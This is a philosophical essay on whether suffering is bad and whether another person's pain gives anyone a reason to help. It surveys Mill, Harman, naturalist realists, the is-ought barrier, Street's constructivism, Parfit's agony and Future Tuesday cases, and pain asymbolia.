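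The move from 2 to 3 looks like a fallacy of composition, because each person may want their own happiness without anyone wanting everyone's. In an 1868 letter to Henry Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, Mill explained that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, "the sum of all these goods must be a good". This makes the addition defensible, but it replaces "a good to A" with "a good", and an egoist accepts only the first. Sayre-McCord defends the change by suggesting that people who desire their own happiness see the happiness itself as good, and not as good only because it is theirs. They would then have to admit that something good happens whenever anyone is happy. But he grants that it would be tricky to settle whether people ever desire happiness as something good only because it is theirs.

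The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests that Mill assumed the moral point of view is impartial. This reading removes the fallacy, but it makes impartiality a premise that people's desires don't support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if the general happiness is a good, Mill has not shown that each person has most reason to promote it. His proof gives some support to the personal reading of the badness claim but very little to the principle of altruism.

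As for step 4, people plainly want virtue, money and fame as well. Mill replies that they first want these things as a means to pleasure and later, by association, as parts of their happiness. Even Sayre-McCord does not accept this psychological claim. The badness claim does not depend on it, because pain can be bad whether or not other things are.

### Harman's burning cat

Mill did not ask whether the badness of pain helps explain why people want it to stop. Gilbert Harman raised this kind of question about all moral observation in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He imagined someone who turns a corner, finds a gang of youths setting fire to a cat, and immediately sees that this is wrong. He compared this to a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton."

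Harman thought that the two observations differ in what explains them. The proton helps explain why the physicist thought that a proton had passed. It left charged particles behind it, droplets formed around them, and she saw the droplets. The burning cat, the witness's eyesight and her moral upbringing seem to explain why she thought the act was wrong, without the further assumption that it really *was* wrong. Moral facts, unlike moral beliefs, do not seem to help explain what people observe. If observations support only the claims that help explain them, they do not support moral claims.

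In a 1985 reply, Nicholas Sturgeon argued that moral facts often do explain things. People ordinarily explain some of what Hitler did by his depravity, and his actions are their reason for believing he was depraved. Sturgeon asked whether the witness would still have believed the act was wrong if it had not been. Two acts cannot differ morally if they are alike in every non-moral respect, so an act that was not wrong would have differed in other ways too. The youths might have been washing the cat, for example. The witness would not then have thought they were doing wrong, so her belief does depend on the moral fact.

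Harman answered that a property can pass this test without explaining anything. Suppose a judge disapproves of exactly the acts that are wrong. If the youths had not been doing the kind of thing he in fact disapproves of, they would have been doing something else, which the witness would not have condemned. The judge's disapproval therefore passes the test, even though we can explain her belief without mentioning him.

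Sturgeon's better objection is that Harman's comparison is unfair. Harman removes the wrongness from the case of the burning cat but keeps everything else, including the witness's upbringing, so the witness still believes the act is wrong. If we remove the proton but keep the trail and the physicist's training, she will likewise still believe that a proton has passed. This is true, but the trail then needs another explanation. If we remove the wrongness, the burning cat and the horrified witness remain, and it is not obvious that anything is left unexplained.

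Whether ordinary evidence can support the claim that suffering is bad depends on what badness is. If the badness of a burn is its unpleasantness, "He screamed because it was so bad" is a good explanation. But the unpleasantness is enough to explain the scream if badness is something beyond it.

### Naturalist realism and the open question

Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and David Brink accepted Harman's demand for explanations and tried to meet it by treating moral facts as natural facts. Boyd compared "good" with "water". People used the word "water" successfully long before they knew chemistry, because water itself shaped how they used the word. He thought "good" similarly refers to something natural, a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with the conditions that help them sustain one another. In his view, people can learn more about goodness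 by seeing how different ways of living turn out.

Railton began with what is good for one person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If Lonnie knew all the facts about himself, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. This can help explain why he feels better after drinking some, and why he may learn to choose them next time. For Railton, what is morally right is what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that ignores a group's interests tends to produce discontent, and people can gradually learn about justice from this pressure. *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* (Sinhababu, 2022) gives a similar example from Brink, who argued that the injustice of apartheid helps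 to explain the protests against it and the instability of the regime.

The main objection is Moore's open question argument, which Hewitt also had to answer. Someone may know that apartheid frustrated millions of people's needs and still ask whether it was bad. Naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and that chemistry answered this question when thinking about the word "water" would not have. Moore's argument therefore works, at best, against people who *define* "good" in natural terms, and not against those who think that investigation can reveal what goodness is.

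This is a good reply, but chemists had samples that everyone agreed were water. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that moral words differ from "water" by imagining a planet whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" to guide their choices, as people on Earth do. People on Earth apply these words according to the results of actions, while the planet's inhabitants follow rules against certain kinds of act. If moral words worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things. Yet if they met and argued about whether to sacrifice one patient to save five, they would seem to disagree about what to do.

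Railton's account builds universal benevolence into the idea of moral rightness, since it counts everyone's interests equally. But he accepts that a person may have no reason to do what is right if his own aims give him no motive to do it, so the burn patient could still deny that he has a reason to help. Naturalism gives more support to the claim that suffering is bad than to the principle of altruism, because unpleasantness is at least a plausible candidate for what badness is.

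### What logic rules out

Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" needs more careful wording than it usually gets. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior produced an awkward inference:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The inference is valid because a true statement remains true when someone adds "or" and any other statement. If line 2 is a moral claim, a moral claim follows from a plain fact. If it is not, it can be combined with another non-moral premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", to yield the conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. Either way, a moral claim follows from non-moral premises.

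Nobody could learn anything about morality from Prior's inference. Charles Pigden pointed out that its validity does not depend on the moral words, since it stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "is a hedgehog". He proved that non-moral premises never logically entail a moral conclusion unless its moral words can be replaced like this. This logical gap is not specific to morality, because premises that do not mention hedgehogs also never entail anything substantial about hedgehogs.

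Greg Restall and Gillian Russell later proved a "barrier theorem" that deals with Prior's dilemma directly. A sentence is *fixed* if changing only the moral standards can never turn it from true to false. It is *fragile* if, whenever it is true, some change in the standards alone would make it false. The theorem states that no consistent set of fixed sentences entails a fragile one. If such a set did, there would be a situation in which its sentences and the fragile conclusion were all true. Some change in the standards alone would then make the conclusion false, while the premises would stay true because they are fixed. But premises that entail a conclusion cannot be true while it is false, so no such set exists.

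Prior's line 2 is neither fixed nor fragile. No change in moral standards can make it false where tea-drinking is common, but a change can make it false where tea-drinking is rare, because there the line is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot. Prior mistakenly assumed that every sentence must be either fixed or fragile.

If one adds objects to a situation instead of changing its moral standards, the same proof shows that no number of reports about particular black ravens entails that all ravens are black. Such reports are still evidence that all ravens are black, and facts could likewise *support* moral claims without entailing them. The theorem covers only entailments that depend on logical form, so it doesn't rule out Lee's view that what pain is like entails that it is bad.

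### Deduction without a moral premise

In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies accepts that no purely logical route leads from facts to values but thinks that people can still deduce moral conclusions from non-moral premises. From "Those teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun", a witness can deduce "They are doing something wrong" without first knowing a general principle about torturing cats. She can then learn the principle by supposing that someone is torturing a cat for fun, deducing that this person is acting wrongly, and concluding that anyone who did so would be acting wrongly. If this is correct, the regress of justification ends at non-moral facts about what the teenagers are doing and doesn't require a moral axiom.

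Smithies's best evidence is that moral knowledge depends on factual knowledge. The witness no longer knows that the teenagers are doing wrong if a trusted expert tells her they are acting in a play. Smithies thinks this is hard to explain if she simply perceived or intuited the wrongness. An intuitionist could reply that she was applying a general principle to the facts. Smithies answers that people can recognise a murder as wrong even when they cannot state a principle that distinguishes it from killing in self-defence.

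But not every necessary connection allows a deduction. Water must contain oxygen, yet an ancient scientist who knew his glass held water could not have deduced that it held oxygen. Smithies also doesn't think moral deductions rest on the meanings of words, since nihilists understand those as well as anyone. He therefore relies on what he calls evidential entailment. One claim evidentially entails another if any possible evidence makes it certain that if the first is true, so is the second.

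This definition makes the proposal less helpful against a sceptic. "The patient is in pain" evidentially entails "something bad is happening to him" only if it is certain, on any evidence, that pain is bad, which is a stronger version of the claim the sceptic doubts. Smithies assumes that there are moral facts, and he offers no general test for evidential entailment. He replies that nobody can give a sceptic about induction a neutral test for good inductive reasoning either, and that his view deserves acceptance because it explains moral knowledge well.

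The comparison is fair for the badness claim, since few people draw the opposite conclusion from a burn. It is less helpful for altruism. One patient reasons, "He is in pain, so I have a reason to help", and another, "His pain is not mine, so it gives me no reason." Smithies says that people are competent at moral deduction in easy cases and less so in hard ones, but this does not show which patient is reasoning competently. His view also implies that if universal benevolence is a necessary truth, a perfectly rational person would be certain of it, and Ross and Broad fell short of perfect rationality. He adds that ordinary standards of rationality are less strict.

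### From reliability to probability

Sinhababu does without deduction and looks for evidence in how people come to hold moral beliefs. His method has three steps:

1. Sort the psychological processes that produce beliefs, grouping together those that work in the same way.
2. Measure the reliability of each process, meaning the proportion of its beliefs that are true.
3. Adjust confidence in a moral claim towards the reliability of the process that led people to believe it.

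The first step is difficult because the same belief can be attributed to different processes. When Rene sees that Elisabeth has sent him a letter, his belief comes from eyesight, which is reliable, but it also comes from "seeing letters or wishful thinking", which is unreliable. Sinhababu rules out the second grouping because eyesight and wishful thinking have different causal structures. He compares processes with chemical substances. We can learn the melting point of all gold from a few samples because all gold has the same atomic structure.

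For the second step, an investigator can check the non-moral beliefs that a process produces or look for contradictions among the moral ones. Suppose that a process leads 70 people to believe that a hospital should always treat the worst burn first, and 30 people to deny it. If the claim is true, 70 per cent of these beliefs are true, and if it is false, 30 per cent are. The investigator can work out these limits without taking a side on the moral question. With an even split, exactly half the beliefs are true, which is no better than tossing a coin. If everyone agrees, the limits are 0 and 100 per cent, and the investigator learns nothing from this method.

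When people split 70–30 over a claim, an investigator who favours the majority needs separate evidence that the process behind their views leads people to the truth more often than not. The split itself does not give the majority's claim a 70 per cent chance of being true. The same process produced the claim and its denial, so if each took its probability from the process's reliability, the two probabilities would be equal. They must add up to 1, so each would be 0.5.

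How one sorts the processes also affects the result. Suppose that 100 people answer ten moral questions, agreeing on nine and splitting 70–30 on the tenth. If one process produced all the answers, up to 970 of the 1,000, or 97 per cent, may be true. If a separate process produced the answers to the tenth question, that process was right at most 70 per cent of the time, and the disagreement does not count against the other nine answers. So disagreement about slavery, sex or punishment weakens the case for the badness claim only if the process that produced those beliefs also produced belief in the badness claim.

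In the third step, earlier evidence still counts. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble from an urn that holds 99 red marbles and one green one, in a dim room where colour vision is right 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 draws, about 10 marbles will be green, and 9 of those will look green. About 990 will be red, and if the errors make red marbles look green, 99 of those will look green too. So a marble that looks green has only a 9 in 108 chance, or about 8 per cent, of being green. Similarly, a nihilist who starts out nearly certain that nothing is bad can still doubt that something is bad when a fairly reliable process indicates that it is. Sinhababu thinks people usually have little other evidence about basic moral claims, in which case reliability should count for much more. But the nihilist may think Harman has already supplied such evidence.

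### Whether reliability carries over to moral beliefs

Sinhababu argues that a process's record on one subject is evidence about its reliability on another. He imagines Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death and expects people in the future to revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but points out that it has never misled him about frozen heads. This is obviously a bad defence. A good record on one subject can likewise be evidence that a process is reliable on another. In 1676 Ole Rømer used telescope observations of one of Jupiter's moons to estimate the speed of light, and came within 30 per cent of the correct figure centuries before any spacecraft could confirm what telescopes showed.

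Sinhababu holds that a process's reliability depends on the conditions it works under, not on its subject matter. Eyesight is bad at detecting bacteria because they are small, and it does better with one unusual species that can grow to three-quarters of a millimetre. He suggests that people's poor grasp of large numbers similarly affects their moral judgement. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The groups offered about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. This is some reason to distrust the feeling that a disaster with a hundred times as many victims is hardly any worse, though the sums may partly reflect what people felt they could afford.

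If Harman is right that moral facts play no part in producing moral beliefs, a process's success on other subjects is much weaker evidence that it can detect moral facts. Sinhababu mentions a case where such success would mislead. Some psychologists think that the process by which people detect other people also leads them to believe in gods. Its excellent record with people would then count in favour of its beliefs about gods, which Sinhababu presumes to be false. He accepts that his method would make this mistake, because a rule that avoided it would also have ruled out Galileo's discoveries. This admission weakens his case against nihilists, who think that moral facts are very much like gods.

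Intuitionists can reply that numbers do not cause beliefs either, yet mathematical intuition is reliable. If people use the same process to think about ethics, its record in mathematics should count as evidence that it is reliable there too. Disagreement can partly test whether it is. If a process was right 95 per cent of the time in mathematics but produced 70–30 splits on moral questions, at most 70 per cent of those moral beliefs would be true, so the process would clearly be less reliable in ethics. This test cannot reveal a failure on claims that hardly anyone denies.

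Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, defends the view that people learn ethical truths through emotions such as guilt and indignation, while admitting that these emotions are often misplaced. For example, a hangover or a foul smell may make an innocent remark seem outrageous. Hutton argues that people can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions if they withhold belief when they notice such signs. Noticing a hangover requires no moral assumptions. But Hutton also describes people who feel indignant at gay couples because they grew up in a homophobic society. They may have no unusual mood to notice, and anyone who calls their indignation misplaced is already making a moral judgement.

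The same problem arises for a parent who feels much more sympathy for their own child with a mild burn than for a stranger with a severe one. Researchers could compare the parent's guesses about each patient's pain with the patients' own reports, but accurate guesses would not show whether the parent is right to give the child's pain more weight.

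## The view that value depends on our attitudes

Anti-realists can easily explain why no test shows whether the parent's partiality is right. On their view, there is nothing for the parent to be right or wrong about apart from people's attitudes. Most anti-realists care about suffering as much as realists do. They think it was a mistake to look for a justification that would hold regardless of what anyone cared about.

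### Street's constructivism

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses "evaluative attitudes" to cover desires, approval and disapproval, judgements about what is good or what one ought to do, and the unreflective sense that something calls for a response. She thinks chimpanzees may share this last attitude. In her view, every evaluative truth depends on at least some of these attitudes, mainly because she thinks realists cannot explain why natural selection would have led people to truths that don't depend on them.

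Constructivists allow that people can be mistaken about their reasons, because they test each of a person's value judgements against the others instead of treating every judgement as correct. On the version Street describes, someone has a reason to do something if they would still judge that they do in reflective equilibrium, once all their judgements fit together. Suppose a man thinks he has a reason to treat a stranger worse because the stranger belongs to another group. If that judgement would not survive his own reflection, he is mistaken, even if he never reflects.

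Berker's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's work, explains the test with her example of a trip to Rome. A traveller judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and that flying is the only way. Street thinks the traveller cannot, in full awareness, also judge that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. If she saw no reason to board, she would not really be judging that she had to go. Street infers that the traveller's judgement sets a standard that applies even when she has the facts wrong. When flying is the only way, she has a reason to fly even if she believes there is a fast train.

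A person's judgements can also conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life, but she doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street favours whichever judgement is more deeply Beth's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her values.

On this view, "my pain is bad" is almost certainly true for the burn patient, because he hates the pain and hardly anything else he values counts against hating it. Street considers this kind of case the hardest for anti-realists, and argues separately that even here the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude towards the sensation. A neighbour's pain gives the patient a reason to help if he cares about the neighbour, or if his other values commit him to caring. That makes a weak principle of altruism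 true for most people. A principle of universal benevolence is true only for people whose commitment to impartiality is deeper than their attachment to themselves and their families, and there are probably few of them.

Both claims therefore become true *for* someone. The impersonal reading of the badness claim is false unless it just states what a person's own values imply. Christine Korsgaard, also a constructivist, hopes to avoid this relativity by showing that some moral judgements would survive scrutiny from every possible standpoint. She would need an argument like Gewirth's that anyone who acts at all is committed to morality. Street thinks no such argument works, and her view seems to imply that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people for fun and had no deeper value that opposed it, would have a reason to torture them.

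### Expressivism and error theory

Constructivists think that moral claims can be true, while expressivists start from what people are doing when they make such claims. Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?* retells R. M. Hare's story about a Swiss student who was staying with Hare's family and became convinced that nothing matters after reading Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*. Hare asked him what we do when we say that something matters. Hare's own answer, which Parfit (2006) quotes, is that we "express our concern about that something". Concern is always somebody's concern, and the student, like nearly everyone, was concerned about many things, so he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered.

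Daily Philosophy adds that, on Hare's account, speakers are only saying something about themselves. Most expressivists would reject this description, because expressing an attitude differs from reporting it. A patient who groans expresses pain without stating that he is in pain. If "suffering is bad" merely reported the speaker's opposition to suffering, someone who replied "no, it isn't" could be reporting a different attitude, and both could be right. Expressivists think the two speakers disagree in the way people do when they vote for and against the same motion.

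On this account, "suffering is bad" expresses opposition to suffering, and "his pain gives me a reason to help" expresses something like a commitment to let his pain count when deciding what to do. Someone who believes in universal benevolence is committed to counting everyone's pain equally. Expressivists don't need to find a fact that makes any of these claims true, but they do need to explain how the claims can appear in arguments. Someone can say "if pain is bad, a good God would not allow it" without opposing pain, so "pain is bad" must have a meaning even when the speaker isn't using it to express opposition. Expressivists have offered several explanations, but none is generally accepted.

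Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie agree with realists about what moral claims mean. On both views, "Suffering is bad" means that suffering is bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. But error theorists think nothing is bad in that way, so the claim is false. For the same reason, they think it is false that a neighbour's pain gives the patient a reason to help regardless of what he wants. They also deny that suffering is good, and they can hate it as much as anyone. They can add that if the patient wants his neighbour's pain to stop, it is sensible for him to press the call button.

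Error theory also exposes a weakness in Hare's treatment of the student. The student may have meant that nothing matters objectively. If so, his discovery that he was concerned about many things was irrelevant, since he could keep all those concerns and still be correct.

### People who already care about suffering

Suppose the patient already minds that his neighbour is in pain. A realist who wants to justify this concern has to show that it matches a fact independent of anyone's attitudes, which is why Harman's question about the burning cat and Carlsmith's about acquaintance with badness are so hard to answer. A constructivist only has to ask whether the concern fits with the patient's other values. If it does, the neighbour's pain is bad by the patient's standards, and there is no further fact for him to have missed. Discovering that his upbringing or evolutionary history caused the concern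 does not undermine it either. Street accepts scientific explanations of where people's values come from, because she thinks evaluative truth depends on the values people have, however they got them.

Much ordinary moral argument works in the same way. Lukas Gloor, who defends moral anti-realism in a series of essays, gives two of Peter Singer's arguments as examples. In one, Singer asks readers to imagine a child drowning in front of them. Most people want to be the sort of person who would save the child, and Singer connects this with giving money to save children overseas. The other argument, about the treatment of animals, relies on people's unwillingness to mistreat any human being, including those who cannot speak or reason, and on their dislike of discrimination based on group membership. Whatever ability someone picks to separate humans from animals, some animals have more of it than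 some humans do. Gloor says that neither argument requires an attitude-independent moral truth. This seems correct, although a reader who feels the inconsistency could also resolve it by caring less about the drowning child.

Berker doubts that constructivists have got rid of the problem of justification. Suppose the patient judges that his neighbour has conclusive reason to get to Rome and can only get there by plane. The patient's judgments then imply that the neighbour has a reason to fly. It doesn't follow that the neighbour *has* such a reason, because the patient may be wrong about what matters for the neighbour. So it is not clear why a person whose own judgments imply that they have a reason must really have one. Street replies that the question is about this person's reasons and nobody else's, and that people are to be identified, in an important sense, with their deepest values.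 Berker answers that the claim that a person's identity determines their reasons is itself a substantive claim about reasons.

This objection is strong. Constructivists may be right that people's reasons depend on what they value, but this does not follow just from a description of what valuing is. They seem to need at least one unproved normative claim, so, like everyone else, they must choose where the chain of reasons stops. Their stopping point does have an advantage over universal benevolence, because nobody has to give up what they care about most to accept it.

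A constructivist who meets an indifferent patient would first look for a mistake by the patient's own standards. The patient may not realise how much pain his neighbour is in, or he may resent people who ignored him when he needed help. But he might know all the facts and have no value that commits him to helping. If so, Street's view implies that he has no reason to press the button. Other people can still blame him, try to change him, or press it themselves, and their own values give them reasons to do so. Gloor accepts that sometimes nobody can say that a person has made an error of reasoning, however outrageous the person's choices are.

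### Parfit's agony argument

Derek Parfit thought it was much harder to accept this result when the suffering was the person's own. His target was subjectivism about reasons, the view that what people have reason to do depends on their present desires, or on those they would have after informed deliberation. Edward sets out the argument, which concerns someone who does not care about future agony:

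1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, this person has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why this argument is more powerful than a similar one about morality. Many subjectivists are willing to say that people who don't care about morality have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that a person has a reason to avoid agony next week only if they care about it now.

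A subjectivist could say that nobody who was thinking clearly would be indifferent to future agony. Parfit replied that if "thinking clearly" just means knowing the facts and reasoning without mistakes, it is hard to predict what someone who did so would want, but that if the subjectivist defines it to exclude indifference to agony, they have already decided that this indifference is irrational.

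Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Parfit agrees that a sensation counts as agony only if the person who has it dislikes it. Sobel thinks such dislikes are plausibly desires, and unusually well-informed ones, because people know very well what their present sensations are like. Subjectivists therefore have good reason to give these dislikes authority. The person in Parfit's argument does not yet have such a dislike, but Sobel considers Parfit's definition of subjectivism surprisingly narrow. On a broader definition, a dislike that someone will feel next week could count today.

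This answer would save subjectivism from the argument, but it fits badly with Street's view that a person's reasons depend on the values they hold now. It also brings back Nagel's parallel between future times and other people. If a dislike that the patient neither feels nor cares about now can give him a reason, he may wonder why his neighbour's dislike gives him none. The subjectivist has to answer, as egoists do, that next week's dislike will be his own.

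### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's most famous example is a man who cares greatly and equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just the name of a day. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains and the fact that it will occur on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

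Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, which Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises and criticises. Street asks readers to imagine such a person in detail, and considers two possibilities.

In the first, which is closest to Parfit's description, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Readers may therefore be objecting to how he treats this other person, which is a moral complaint rather than one about his rationality.

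In the second, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he is having it. Street calls him Indy and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle in which, every Tuesday, he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals. His attitudes now fit together at all times, but he is very unlike any actual person. He also seems much less irrational, since he does not suffer from Tuesday pains in the ordinary way.

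Chappell objects that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. His pains feel different on that day, and he may be responding sensibly to the difference. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. A test of Parfit's claim needs pains that feel the same on both days, so Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. In both cases a machine produces the whole experience, and on Tuesday it also convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to Tuesday suffering, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

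This criticism succeeds against Street's use of Indy. She shows that we can easily misjudge a strange person when the description is thin, but she makes Indy look reasonable by taking away his suffering. Her first possibility helps her more, although Parfit specified that the man fully accepts that he will be the one who suffers on Tuesday.

A constructivist can accept that someone who chose Tuesday in Chappell's test would be making no mistake, and still explain why he seems to be making one. People who imagine him judge his choice by their own values, and by those it is terrible. Any actual person who made that choice would almost certainly have other values that it went against, such as a general wish not to suffer. This explanation is coherent, but accepting it means setting aside the judgement that he is making a mistake, which many people find more certain than any theory of reasons.

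The man seems to go wrong partly because he draws an arbitrary line. Hauke points out in *Against Subjectivism* that he could remove the arbitrariness by no longer caring about future pain at all. His attitudes would then be more consistent, but he would be worse off, and Hauke thinks he would only be "more consistently irrational". If that is right, making his attitudes more coherent cannot correct his mistake, which is a failure to respond to what agony is like.

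### Gloor on irreducible reasons

Realists like Parfit say that this man is ignoring a reason, so they need to explain what a reason is. Parfit held that the concept is too basic to define, and that people can grasp it only by thinking thoughts that contain it, such as the thought that everyone always has a reason to want to avoid agony. David Chalmers calls such concepts "bedrock" concepts. In many disputes, people can make progress by dropping the disputed word. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there may discover that one means vibrations in the air and the other what a listener hears. According to Parfit, nobody can replace the word "reason" in this way without changing the subject.

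Gloor doubts that the idea of reasons that don't depend on our attitudes is clear. He invents "super-reasons", attitude-independent properties that make certain acts the ones people ought to perform. By stipulation, nobody knows anything else about them, so for all anyone knows, there is a super-reason to clap three times every Friday. It is hard to see what such a property would be, or why anyone should care about it. A realist can make the idea less mysterious by tying reasons to things people recognise as important, such as agony. But Gloor thinks that the closer realists bring reasons to what people already care about, the more their view resembles naturalism, or they simply recommend what an anti-realist would do anyway.

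A realist can reply that super-reasons are a caricature, because people learn the concept of a reason together with clear examples and not as an empty label. Time and consciousness are also hard to define, but few people conclude that they don't understand those words. These replies show that an indefinable concept can be legitimate, but they don't answer Gloor's main question, which is how thinking about agony picks out an irreducible property and not just people's very strong aversion to agony.

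Gloor also denies that, without such truths, any moral view is as good as any other. He compares moral questions to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. It makes no sense to ask which animal it really is, but once someone is talking about the duck, some statements about its beak are false. Similarly, once people have settled on a standard, such as reducing involuntary suffering, many moral claims are true or false by that standard, and it can take hard work to find out which. People also don't choose their standards at random, since they already care about some things before they begin to reflect.

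Some realists object that anti-realism undermines itself, because if no belief is really justified, neither is belief in anti-realism. Gloor answers that "really justified" is the realist's notion, and that people can still believe what they observe and what follows from premises they accept. That answer seems fair, but the comparison with the drawing is imperfect, because someone who sees the rabbit isn't missing anything important about the drawing, while most people think that someone who sees nothing bad in agony is missing something.

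### What is wrong with the indifferent person

Realists think that anti-realists cannot account for that judgement. An expressivist can call the indifferent man wrong, and can add that he would be wrong even if everyone shared his attitude, since saying so also expresses opposition to indifference. A constructivist can call him wrong by the standards of people who care. Neither can say there is a reason he has overlooked. In *On what matters*, Parfit (2011) called such views "close to Nihilism", because he believed normativity either involves irreducibly normative facts or is an illusion.

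Gloor responds that calling people objectively wrong has rarely accomplished anything. That is probably true, and realists have no special way to persuade the indifferent man either. But the question was whether he is mistaken, and he could be mistaken even if nobody could convince him. Anti-realists do better when they accept that he isn't mistaken, and argue that this is easier to believe than that there are reasons nobody can define or detect.

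We are much more confident that the patient is mistaken about his own agony than about his neighbour's. Parfit allowed that having no concern for other people, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He did think it irrational to care greatly about strangers who live less than a mile away and hardly at all about those a little further off. But that criticism applies only to someone who already cares about some strangers and draws an arbitrary line between them, not to a patient who has never cared about anyone in the other beds.

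## Whether pain is bad because of how it feels or because it is disliked

People who doubt that a neighbour's pain gives someone any reasons usually still think that his own burn does. A realist will probably say that the burn is bad because it feels awful, and an anti-realist that it is bad because he hates it. If the feeling alone makes it bad, its badness does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and people might learn of it from the experience itself. If the burn is bad only because he dislikes it, then one of the realists' favourite examples is a value that depends on an attitude. Ordinary burns cannot settle the question because they feel awful and people also hate them, so philosophers have looked for cases where only one of the two is present.

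### Street's dilemma

Street discusses the narrow claim that someone's pain gives that person a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it. She thinks that if realism fails here, it also fails for the claim that the pain gives other people reasons. Her argument uses the proposed condition that a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. This kind of dislike requires no language. A bear dislikes a sensation if it feels a push to get away from it, or feels distress while it lasts and relief when it stops. On this condition, dislike makes a sensation a pain, as Juliet's love makes Romeo her beloved.

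A realist has to accept or reject the condition. If the realist rejects it, people can have pains they do not dislike. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medicine stops the pain from bothering him. A second drug makes him enjoy the sensation, as people enjoy a massage. He decides to let the leg heal because he needs to walk, but he counts losing the sensation as a small drawback. The realist has to say that the patient is mistaken and that the sensation still gives him a reason to get rid of it. Street finds this implausible, and most readers will probably agree. She adds that animals that enjoyed the feeling of breaking bones would have left few descendants, so people would have come to dislike such sensations whether or not they were bad.

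If the realist accepts the condition, the man on the miracle drug is not in pain, so he is no longer a problem for the realist. But Street argues that accepting it concedes the main point, since pain is then bad partly because the creature that has it dislikes it.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Street herself notes that realists can accept that Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, and that he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists say only that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever anyone thinks about it. Similarly, they can say that the patient's dislike may be part of what is bad about pain, and that having the sensation and disliking it may together be bad whatever anyone, including the patient, thinks about being in that state.

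The claim that suffering is bad also holds whichever side of the dilemma we accept, since the man who enjoys the sensation in his leg is not suffering. Street's argument is a problem only for the realist's explanation of why the claim is true.

### Patients who do not mind their pain

Street's first patient is imaginary, but some real patients seem to resemble him. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. In a passage quoted in Bramble's *Passé Pains*, she smiles and winces a little at a pinprick, says "Oh, pain, that hurts", laughs, and holds her hand out further. Neurologists call the condition pain asymbolia. *Pain asymbolia*, a history of the condition, reports that Schilder recorded eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, and suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors think. *Deep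 Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total in the medical literature at about 30 cases.

In the best-known later report, from 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who could feel a painful stimulus and identify it as painful, but did not pull away from it, wherever on the body the researchers applied it. The patients showed either no emotion or the wrong one. They also did not react to threatening gestures, and five ignored verbal threats. They seemed unworried by their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves.

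Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no later study has reproduced asymbolia after insula damage, and describes a patient who had lost much of the insula on both sides and still found pain distressing. That case is not decisive. *Designing Brains for Pain* points out that other pain-related areas of his brain were intact and that nobody had precisely measured his responses to painful stimuli. For the question about value, where the damage is matters less than what these patients feel, and there are at least three possibilities for what they feel.

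People with pain asymbolia may feel the sensation that normally accompanies an injury without any unpleasantness. That would show that the sensation is harmless by itself, which someone who thinks that pain is bad because it feels *unpleasant* can accept. Or they may feel the unpleasantness and not dislike it, which would test the two views against each other. Bramble thinks that the woman's wince and her words suggest this. But the woman also had sensory aphasia, which impairs the understanding of language, so her words are poor evidence of what she felt. *Pain suffering and the self* offers a third reading, that people with asymbolia are detached from their own pain. This fits their indifference to threats, which a loss of unpleasantness alone would not obviously explain.

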